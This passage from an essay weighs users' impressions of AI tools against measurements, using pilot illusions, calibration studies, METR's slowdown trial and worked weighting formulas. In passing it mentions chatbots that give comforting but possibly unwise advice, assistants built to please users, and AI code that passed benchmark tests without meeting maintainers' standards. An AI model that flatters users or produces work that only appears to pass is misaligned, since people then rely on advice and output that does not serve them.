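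Pilots learn to apply something close to the strong rule to their sense of balance. If an aircraft rolls to the left slowly enough, the inner ear doesn't register it. When the pilot sees the tilt on an instrument and levels the wings, the aircraft seems to lean to the right, and the feeling can last a long time. Ezekiel Duran, who manages an education programme for pilots at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes that disoriented pilots must rely on their instruments until the false sensation fades. An instructor quoted by NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, says pilots hear "trust the instruments" from their first lessons but tend to fall back on instinct when they are overloaded. An FAA brochure therefore recommends that they experience the illusions on the ground first, for example in a rotating chair. An AI user does much the same thing by writing down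 an estimate and then comparing it with a time log.

### Signs that don't depend on the feeling

The first premise is true, but it doesn't justify ignoring every impression. Elga's pilot has a reason for doubt because she has seen her altitude. On the runway she would have no such reason, even though a hypoxic pilot and a healthy one might feel alike. Elga distinguishes evidence of a particular risk from the general possibility that a belief can seem right and be wrong. That possibility applies to every belief, including beliefs about measurements, so it can't be a reason to trust measurements and distrust impressions.

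The pilot example also shows a gap in the second premise. A pilot who can't tell by introspection whether she is thinking clearly can still read her altimeter, and AI users can likewise check external signs without relying on the feeling itself. A felt time saving is suspect if the task was short or the user threw away most of the output. An opinion about a tool's formulas is fairly safe if a broken formula fails at once. The premise is closest to true when users judge whether a single answer is correct, since people's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones in the experiments with law-school problems.

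The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes two principles that differ much as the strong and weak rules do. Under the first, people should give up a belief unless they have good independent reason to trust it. Under the second, they should give it up if they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Christensen and the philosopher Katia Vavova argue that the first, unlike the second, leads to scepticism about a great many things. The strong rule resembles the first principle because it counts impressions as worthless until there is independent reason to trust them.

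The word "independent" matters in both. A pilot at high altitude might do ten calculations, count each one as correct because it seems correct, and conclude that hypoxia doesn't affect her. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A user does the same when she decides she is good at spotting an assistant's errors because all the answers she accepted looked right to her.

Schoenfield (2022) is less hopeful that anyone can draw a principled line. She thinks we can't settle when to give in to a doubt of this kind by reasoning that aims at the truth, so people who give up beliefs because of such doubts have no good explanation of why they don't doubt everything. If she is right, neither rule has a complete philosophical justification. The analyst can still check how far her past estimates were from her logs, which is enough to decide how to treat her next estimate.

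### Adding a poor judge to a good instrument

Whether the third premise is true depends on how people combine the two. Suppose that several earlier tests have taught the analyst how wrong her estimates of time saved tend to be. On the log scale, they are too high by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around that average. (METR's developers were too high by about 0.4.) Her log of 12 briefings has a standard error of 0.18. If the errors in the log and in her impression are independent, an equal mix of the two has a typical error of

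√(0.15² + (0.18² + 0.2²) ÷ 4) = 0.20

where 0.15 is half of her bias. If she subtracts the bias first, that term disappears.

| Estimate | Typical error (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Impression alone | 0.36 |
| Time log alone | 0.18 |
| Average of the log and the impression | 0.20 |
| Average of the log and the corrected impression | 0.13 |

Mixing her raw impression into the log makes it less accurate, as expected from the third premise, but mixing in the corrected impression improves it as much as timing about nine more briefings would. The best weights would hardly improve on a simple average here, so she doesn't need to find them exactly.

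These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Her log and her impression cover the same briefings, so a run of unusually easy ones would push both in the same direction. She also needs those earlier tests to know her bias, and few users have done even one.

The studies of clinical prediction don't contradict this result, because they don't show that formulas work best without human reports. Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings and people's descriptions of themselves among the information a formula can combine. One formula that Bishop and Trout describe predicts how long psychiatric patients will stay in hospital, partly from a clinician's rating of how well each patient understands their own condition. Another predicts whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they have sex. In a study of 42 couples, all 12 who said they were unhappy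 fought more often than they had sex, compared with only two of the 30 who said they were happy.

A formula can even outperform the expert it imitates. Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to diagnose patients as neurotic or psychotic from personality-test scores, then built a formula to imitate each psychologist. Of the 29 formulas, 26 made more accurate diagnoses than the psychologists they imitated. Psychologists first thought that the formulas did better because they applied the experts' own methods without lapses of concentration. Bishop and Trout reject that explanation, because formulas with random weights also beat experts, provided each piece of evidence counted in the right direction. On either account, the lesson for a user is to decide once how to adjust her impressions and then adjust them the same way every time.

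### Overriding the measurement

People who are free to override a formula seldom apply it consistently. Meehl recognised that they should sometimes override it. Suppose a formula accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema in a given week, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore its prediction.

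Bishop and Trout report that people usually see more good reasons to override a formula than there are. In several studies, people who could override a formula made worse predictions than the formula did alone, sometimes after researchers had told them it was more reliable than experts. The exception is experts who have a well-tested theory of the subject and rely on something the formula leaves out.

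The analyst can use the broken-leg exception, a decisive fact that her measurements don't reflect, to judge when to depart from her log. Suppose the log shows that she writes briefings faster with the assistant, but her next briefing depends on handwritten letters, which the assistant often misreads. The exception applies because none of the briefings in her test involved handwriting and she knows how it would slow her down. A mere feeling that today's briefing would go better without the assistant isn't enough. She could list a few exceptions in advance and count how often she uses them.

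Deciding what to do is harder when the whole situation has changed, for instance because the company has replaced the model behind the assistant. Bishop and Trout discuss a similar problem with a formula for predicting violent reoffending, which researchers developed mainly with Canadian psychiatric patients. Someone might have to make such predictions in India, with no time to test the formula there. Feeling confident in their own judgement would be no reason to think it would do better than the formula, even if they preferred to trust it.

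That argument relies on the formula having worked well with several other groups. Measurements of AI's effect on speed have no comparable record. AI sped programmers up in one trial and slowed them down in another. An old result about a different tool may therefore be no better a guide to a new tool than the impression of someone who has used it for a month.

### Instruments that someone has tested

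Pilots have good reason to trust their altimeters. US regulations forbid instrument flight in controlled airspace unless someone has tested and inspected the altimeter within the previous 24 months (eCFR, *Altimeter system and altitude reporting equipment tests and inspections*). Pilots also compare their instruments with one another to catch a faulty one, according to Aero Corner's *Spatial Disorientation in Aviation*.

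Nobody inspects measures of AI's helpfulness in this way, and researchers have found that some don't track what people wanted to know. Much of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automatic tests would not have satisfied maintainers, and firms that adopted AI agents wrote more lines of code without clearly finishing more tasks. A manager who relied on either measure instead of impressions would still have had an unreliable guide, and might have trusted it more because it was a number.

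A defender of the strong rule could answer that people should fix a faulty measure instead of going back to their impressions. That is sound advice, and a measure's weakness doesn't make impressions any better. But the third premise is about adding unreliable impressions to a good measure, so it doesn't apply until there is a good measure.

Aviation is closer to the weak rule than the slogan suggests. The FAA brochure tells pilots to rely on their instruments at night or in poor visibility, when they can't check their position by looking out of the window. Duran also advises disoriented pilots to tell air traffic control what they are experiencing, and to hand over the controls if someone else can take them. Pilots who follow this advice stop flying by their sense of balance but still treat their disorientation as a reason to let someone else fly.

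### What users lose without first-person evidence

The argument for going by measurement alone is about overall impressions. Someone who follows that rule may also discard other first-person evidence, such as felt effort, doubts and noticed errors.

Effort, enjoyment and distress are part of what it means for a tool to help. If the assistant makes it less upsetting for the analyst to write about evictions, it has helped her, however long the letters take. A defender of measurement alone can reply that she should measure distress too, by rating it after each letter. This is a good reply, because a rating made at the time is more reliable than a general belief formed over months, and she doesn't have to judge how much the tool helped. But her ratings are still first-person evidence, and nobody has a far better way to find out how upsetting a letter was to write. Even Schwitzgebel, one of introspection's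 best-known critics, denies being its enemy. In *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013), he says its real foes are people who think they have a far better way to find out what they care about.

Someone has to choose which outcome to measure. The charity can't tell from its logs whether to care more about time, wrong figures or how well its analyst knows the subject. Defenders of measurement alone would answer that this is a judgement about values, which someone can make before forming any impression of the tool. That is mostly right, but people also discover what matters to them by using a tool. Some developers at BNY Mellon valued being able to solve problems without interrupting colleagues, and a manager who had planned a study around task times would probably have missed that.

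**Many measurements consist of users' reports.** METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown came from hours that the developers recorded themselves. Someone who would go by measurement alone can reply that hours worked are a modest claim that others can check, as METR did with screen recordings, while "AI made me faster" is a bigger claim that rests on an imagined comparison. This is convincing, but it means accepting some first-person evidence and judging each kind by how accurate it has proved when checked.

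Unease may be the first sign that a measurement has missed something. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was slightly off while its A/B tests looked good, and METR learned from developers' comments that they were withholding tasks. Someone who favors going by measurement alone can object that people remember the hunches that proved right. Bishop and Trout describe a study by Thomas Gilovich in which gamblers recorded their thoughts about their bets on football games. The gamblers discussed their losses at length but explained them away as flukes, and they took their wins at face value. People may treat failed hunches the same way, so a few famous successes are weak evidence of how often unease is justified.

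A hunch doesn't have to be right often to be worth checking, though. Suppose the analyst feels uneasy about a figure. Checking it would take ten minutes, and she would lose three hours if an error reached the director. If her unease is right one time in five, it doesn't justify concluding that the figure is wrong, but checking takes ten minutes and saves her 36 on average. If it is right one time in 20, checking saves only nine minutes on average and isn't worth it.

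**Most uses of AI will never be measured.** The analyst may ask her assistant 20 small questions a day, and she can't flip a coin and keep a log for each. The defender can suggest that she borrow results from published experiments on similar tasks. This sometimes works well. For example, someone who has read about Yu and colleagues' tests might stop asking a chatbot for facts they already know. But the analyst still has to judge which experiment resembles her own case, and for many uses there isn't one. If she then gives her experience no weight, she has to rely on habit, advertising or what her colleagues do, which aren't measurements either.

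**Distrusting yourself has drawbacks too.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a witness who saw someone close up and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. The witness should have some doubts, but disregarding what they saw is also hard to justify. Richard Foley's *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) and Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) argue that some trust in oneself is unavoidable, because people can't show that their faculties are reliable without using them. The analyst relies on hers when she reads the clock and when she decides that her log is trustworthy.

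The defender can fairly reply that the strong rule applies only to judgements of how much a tool helped. People who follow it can still trust themselves about much else, just as a pilot who ignores her sense of balance still trusts her eyes to read the dials.

Distrusting your own impression still has a drawback when the impression was right. If Elga's pilot has calculated correctly, her doubts make her less confident of a conclusion that her figures support. Some philosophers think she should therefore stay confident. Others answer that it would be reckless to fly out over the Pacific relying on a calculation she has good reason to doubt. Giving up some correct beliefs for safety makes sense when a mistake could kill someone, but less so when the worst outcome is spending an afternoon writing up minutes slowly.

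### Calibrating introspection

In *Calibrating Introspection* (2015), the philosopher Maja Spener offers a principled way to separate good introspective judgements from bad ones. She thinks that introspection often misleads people but that it would be absurd to reject all of it.

Spener proposes that it is rational to treat an introspective judgement as knowledge when doing so helps to explain what someone is able to do in their situation. A birdwatcher can focus her binoculars again and again partly because she knows how blurred the bird looks to her. People order roughly the right amount of food because they know how hungry they feel. They can also notice that they are thinking in a rush and slow down to plan properly. Someone can have such an ability without using it, as when the birdwatcher could focus her binoculars but decides not to.

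Schwitzgebel thinks people are overconfident about their inner lives because nobody can correct them. Spener replies that everyday failures correct them, since someone who misjudges how hungry they are ends up with leftovers or still wants more. She compares introspection to a voice in your head that announces each morning whether your bus will be late. If the voice had been right for months, it would be reasonable to believe it even when the radio said the buses were on time.

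Spener's proposal also limits how much detail to trust in an introspective judgement. Diners often leave a bite or wish for a little more, so they seem to know whether they are very hungry or only slightly hungry, but not exactly how hungry. She calls the judgements that introspection gets right "middle-of-the-road". They are more informative than "I am in pain now" but can't settle theoretical questions, such as how much of a scene a person sees sharply at once.

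Applied to AI tools, this favours modest observations made during the work. Observations such as "I have lost the thread of this explanation" and "I've been skimming for ten minutes" help to explain how the analyst can go back and reread the right passage. "The assistant saved me a fifth of my time" doesn't seem to explain anything she can do. METR's developers held a similar belief that was false, and still did skilled work. They could fix bugs just as well without knowing how much time AI had saved them, so their work never corrected the belief.

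One difficulty with the proposal is that people have to know what their abilities are before they can use them to vouch for their feelings, and they often don't. Spener acknowledges this, citing research showing that people misjudge how accurately they can testify as eyewitnesses and how fairly they can interview men and women for jobs. She wants such research to correct everyday opinion. So a user who believes she is good at choosing which tasks to give an assistant must test that ability first. Spener's approach therefore fits the weak rule better than it fits any general trust in experience, because it relies on measurement to settle what people can do.

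Abilities can also have explanations other than introspection. A diner might order the right size of pizza because he remembers that a medium was enough last time, and the analyst might choose tasks well because she copies an experienced colleague. Spener claims only that introspection is sometimes the best explanation, so users have to work out when it is.

Mckilliam (2025) explains that sceptics argue it may be impossible to detect errors in introspection, because experience is private and introspection is complicated. This is a serious problem for scientists who study consciousness. It matters less for judging an AI tool, because users can compare their impressions with their speed, correctness and understanding, which are not private.

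An analyst could test whether her feeling of having lost track of an explanation predicts how well she will remember it. She reads ten of an AI assistant's explanations and marks the ones where she notices the feeling. The next day she explains all ten from memory, and a colleague who hasn't seen the marks scores her. If she scores clearly lower on the marked explanations, she has good reason to stop and reread whenever the feeling comes. If she scores no lower on them, the feeling is a poor guide to what she will remember, even if she is certain she had it.

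## Deciding how much weight the impression deserves

Testing a single feeling against ten marked explanations takes two days and a patient colleague, so the analyst will do it for very few of her impressions. She needs a quicker way to decide how far to trust the rest. She can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Is the claim about her experience, or about something outside it?
2. Does clear feedback arrive soon?
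3. Has she seen comparable work done without the tool?
4. Did someone select the tool for making this impression?
5. What would a mistake cost?

If the claim is only about experience, such as "these letters upset me less", she can rely on a note she made at the time and skip the next three questions, which help her judge how likely a claim about the outside world is to be right. The question about stakes comes last because it affects how sure she needs to be before acting on the impression, not whether the impression is right.

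### When experience teaches people to judge well

The question about feedback comes from research on expert intuition. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments, while Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree, but after working on the subject together for several years, they found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

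Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feeling confident in an impression doesn't make it reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, whatever its quality. This is a problem when judging a chatbot's answer, because even a false answer usually fits together well.

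Experts can also be skilled at one task and poor at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may judge hard financial data well but signs of fraud badly. An AI user therefore has to consider, for each claim about the tool, whether they get feedback on that claim. A programmer learns within seconds whether the assistant's code runs, but she never finds out how long she would have taken to write it herself. With practice she may get better at predicting which code will run but no better at judging how much time she saved.

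Sometimes feedback is quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Something similar, though milder, could happen to someone who hands all work of one kind to an AI tool. If her own skill fades, her rare attempts to work alone will go badly, and the tool will seem more helpful than it would have when she started. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility for developers with long experience of AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, who after months of working with AI found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) when they worked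 without it.

When the analyst asks whether she has seen comparable work done without the tool, her memories of working without it two years ago are a poor substitute for a recent example. A colleague's unaided work may be a better comparison. METR (2026) recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers about AI's benefits rather than the workers themselves, whose answers might be more biased.

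The question about selection matters most for consumer chatbots. If an employer chose a tool because it passed tests on the employer's own work, selection is less likely to explain the analyst's good impression.

### What feedback can correct

People can learn to correct their confidence quickly if someone shows them their record. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. The participants improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

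In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on their calibration improved it in a single step, while learning only how the forecasts had turned out had very little effect. An AI user who notices mistakes one at a time is getting the less useful kind of feedback, and would learn more from a summary such as "you were 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time".

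Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared such feedback with teaching people about the subject. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their own calibration with advice on improving it, another heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest received neither. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

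| | Graph of own calibration | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on hard slides | 19 → 11 points | 18 → 18 points | 19 → 17 points |
| Share right on hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence on easy slides | 4 → −2 points | 4 → 11 points | 5 → 2 points |

The graph made students less overconfident but did not improve their discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides but made students more overconfident on the easy ones. So an AI user can learn to correct for her bias by seeing her own record, but she has to know more about the subject to tell a good answer from a bad one.

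A small amount of feedback can help people predict their own performance more accurately. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, gave 164 people a memory task that involved dragging certain circles to the correct side of a box. Half predicted their score before each of five practice rounds, then saw the prediction next to the result. Their predictions for the main task were then off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for people who had practised without predictions or feedback. In a second experiment, with 416 people, making predictions without seeing the results didn't help.

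Some illusions are harder to correct. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* reports four experiments in which people studied lists of words and judged how well they would remember them. Irrelevant features, such as the size of the print, distorted some of these judgements. Showing people their prediction and result for each word didn't correct this. In one experiment, also telling them about the illusions partly corrected one of them, a tendency to misjudge how much memory changes over time.

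None of these studies involved AI. Maier and colleagues did test feedback on AI users, in an experiment where 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. Between problems, some people saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of a correct answer on a later test without AI by about half. For someone who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of solving a problem, that means about 69%. Offering people more points for using less help made no clear difference. The experiment shows that feedback can improve how people use a tool, but its main outcomes were requests for answers and test scores, so it is not evidence that feedback makes people's impressions of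 the tool more accurate.

Your confidence in yourself may also be a better guide to how well you'll do a task than your confidence in the AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who felt more confident in themselves before a task gave more complete answers, and seeing AI advice didn't change this relationship. Their confidence in the AI was unrelated to how well they did.

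### Combining an impression with a measurement

A user who has both a measurement and an impression can average them, giving less weight to one if it is much noisier than the other. The analyst could take a simple average because her log and her corrected impression were about equally precise.

Let *m* be the measured effect on log time and *s* its standard error. Let *i* be the impression on the same scale, *b* the bias of such impressions, and *u* the spread of individual errors around that bias. Subtracting the bias gives *i* − *b*, and a weighted average of the two is

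estimate = *w*(*i* − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*m*

where *w* is the weight of the impression. If the errors in the two are independent, the variance of this estimate is *w*²*u*² + (1 − *w*)²*s*². Setting its derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes the variance as small as possible:

*w* = (1/*u*²) ÷ (1/*u*² + 1/*s*²)

Each source's weight is proportional to one over its variance, so an impression with twice the spread of the measurement gets a quarter of the measurement's weight. The standard error of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ √(1/*u*² + 1/*s*²), which is smaller than either source's own.

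Suppose a programmer flips a coin to decide whether to use her AI assistant on each of 40 tasks, and finds that she took 10% more time with it, with a standard error of 0.25 on the log scale. Yet she feels that it cuts her time by 30%. She has never compared such a feeling with recorded times, so she doesn't know her own bias and instead uses the average from METR's 2025 trial, where developers believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. On the log scale, that is an error of log(0.80) − log(1.19), or about −0.40. She also has to guess how much individuals differ from this average, and assumes a spread of 0.40.

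| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | log(1.10) | 0.10 |
| Impression | log(0.70) | −0.36 |
| Corrected impression | −0.36 + 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Weight of the impression | (1/0.40²) ÷ (1/0.40² + 1/0.25²) | 0.28 |
| Combined estimate | 0.28 × 0.04 + 0.72 × 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Standard error | 1 ÷ √(1/0.40² + 1/0.25²) | 0.21 |

Her best estimate is that she takes about 8% more time with the assistant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 28% less time to 64% more, so she still doesn't know whether it speeds her up. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 3% less time, so whether the assistant appears to help or hinder her depends entirely on the bias figure she borrowed.

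The estimate of that bias is uncertain because it comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools, and METR thinks later tools probably did speed developers up. If people still believe that AI saves them 20%, and it now does, the bias is gone even though no one has become a better judge. So the programmer should repeat the calculation with a bias of zero. She should also work out how much weight her impression would have deserved if she had tested only ten tasks and found the same 10%. With a quarter as many tasks, the standard error doubles to 0.50, and the weight rises to 0.61.

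| | Borrowed bias of −0.40 | Bias of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Test of 40 tasks | 8% more time | 3% less time |
| Test of 10 tasks | 7% more time | 16% less time |

With the smaller test, the answer depends much more on what she assumes about her bias. If she doubts the borrowed figure, she can widen the spread. For example, if she thinks the figure could easily be off by 0.30 in her case, the spread becomes √(0.40² + 0.30²), or 0.50, and the weight of her impression in the 40-task test falls from 0.28 to 0.20. Once she has a few tests, it would be better to calculate her own bias and use that instead.

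The formula also assumes that errors in the log and in the impression are independent, which is doubtful if she keeps the log herself. If she expects the assistant to be fast, she may start the clock late on assisted tasks or leave out the minutes she spent rewriting a prompt, and the same expectation makes her feel that she saved time. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, giving the impression a weight of 0.28 produces a standard error of 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would get from the test alone. The best weight would then be only about 0.10, and it would reach zero at a correlation of about 0.63. The developers in METR's study kept logs that agreed well with their screen recordings, so people can keep honest logs, but an automatic timer costs nothing and makes the assumption easier to defend.

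### Four users

A programmer, a student, a person seeking advice and a clinician might each say that an AI tool has helped. Each claim in the table is about more than experience, so the other four questions apply to all of them.

| | Programmer: "It makes me faster" | Student: "I understand this now" | Person seeking advice: "That was good advice" | Clinician: "It improves my diagnoses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
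| Clear feedback soon? | On bugs, but not on time saved | Not until the exam | Rarely | For some conditions |
| Seen comparable work without the tool? | Yes, though perhaps long ago | Seldom on the same topic | No | Yes, but own skill may have changed |
| Tool selected for this impression? | Partly | Partly | Yes, for many consumer chatbots | Depends on how the hospital chose it |
| Cost of a mistake | Some slow afternoons | A failed exam | A lost job or friendship | Harm to a patient |

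The programmer should give her overall impression of speed little weight, about a quarter if she also has results from a 40-task test. But a mistake would do her little harm, so she can keep using the assistant while she is unsure. She can put more trust in her sense of which tasks suit it best, since the developers in METR's study judged that fairly well. Her easiest useful check is to run an automatic timer on her next ten tasks, some with the assistant and some without, and guess how long each one took before looking. If she guesses too low on the assisted tasks but not on the others, she has found one source of her error.

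The student should give his feeling of understanding almost no weight until he has solved a problem alone. An exam gives clear feedback, but too late to change how he studied. He can get the same feedback in five minutes by closing the chat, predicting whether he can solve a new problem, trying it on paper and checking the answer key. He could also tally how often he asks for the complete answer, which is a simple version of the messages that Maier and colleagues showed to learners.

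A person seeking advice is in the worst position to judge whether the tool is helping. Suppose a chatbot has encouraged her to leave her job. She knows at once that the advice is comforting, but it may take years to find out whether it was wise, and even then she won't know how staying would have turned out. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar pattern among psychotherapists and finance professionals, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term failures, which makes them overconfident. Her satisfaction with the advice therefore deserves almost no weight.

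Her easiest check is a premortem, a method that Klein developed for project teams. The members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. She can imagine that she took the advice and regrets it a year later. If one of her reasons is that she ran out of savings, and the chatbot never asked about her savings, she knows to look into them before resigning. The premortem can reveal gaps in the advice, but it can't show that the advice is right. With this much at stake, she should also talk to someone who knows her line of work and has nothing to gain from pleasing her.

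How much weight a clinician's impression deserves depends on the condition being diagnosed. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists physicians both among the professions that show expertise and among those that perform poorly, because they are skilled at some tasks and not others. If a laboratory result confirms or refutes a diagnosis the next day, the clinician can learn how good the tool's suggestions are, so his impression deserves some weight. If patients go home and never return, he can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one, and his impression deserves very little. Training in AI is not enough to change that, given how far planted errors lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course.

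A doctor can check with little effort whether an AI tool is helping by writing down his own diagnosis before he sees the tool's. The two will differ in perhaps 12 of 100 cases, and he can follow those up to see which diagnosis was right. These cases are the most informative because the tool can change his diagnosis only where the two differ. He should also follow up a few randomly chosen cases in which they agreed, since both may have missed the same thing. But when a mistake could seriously harm a patient, even a good record on 100 cases doesn't justify skipping the usual tests.

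### When distrust is the mistake

People can trust themselves too little. In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, people who received no feedback predicted that they would remember 47% of the circles and actually remembered 65%. They could also use reminders, but then earned fewer points per circle. Someone who remembers 60% unaided and 100% with reminders earns more without them once a circle remembered with a reminder is worth less than six points, compared with ten for one remembered unaided. Participants kept using reminders even when relying on their own memory would have earned them more. Five rounds of prediction and feedback roughly halved this error.

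An AI user can make the same kind of mistake by insisting on a test she doesn't need. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an assistant to sort 400 scanned receipts by supplier and date. It takes her an hour including corrections, and she feels that it saves her about 14 hours. She sorted receipts by hand until last month, so she has a recent comparison. She matches every receipt to the bank statement the same afternoon, so a misfiled one soon turns up and takes a minute to fix. It makes little difference whether the company designed the assistant to please her, because its manner doesn't affect whether the receipts match the statement.

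Even if her estimate is as far off as those of the developers in METR's study, she still saves about nine hours. To measure the saving properly, she would have to spend at least one more long day sorting receipts by hand, and she would keep using the assistant whatever the result.
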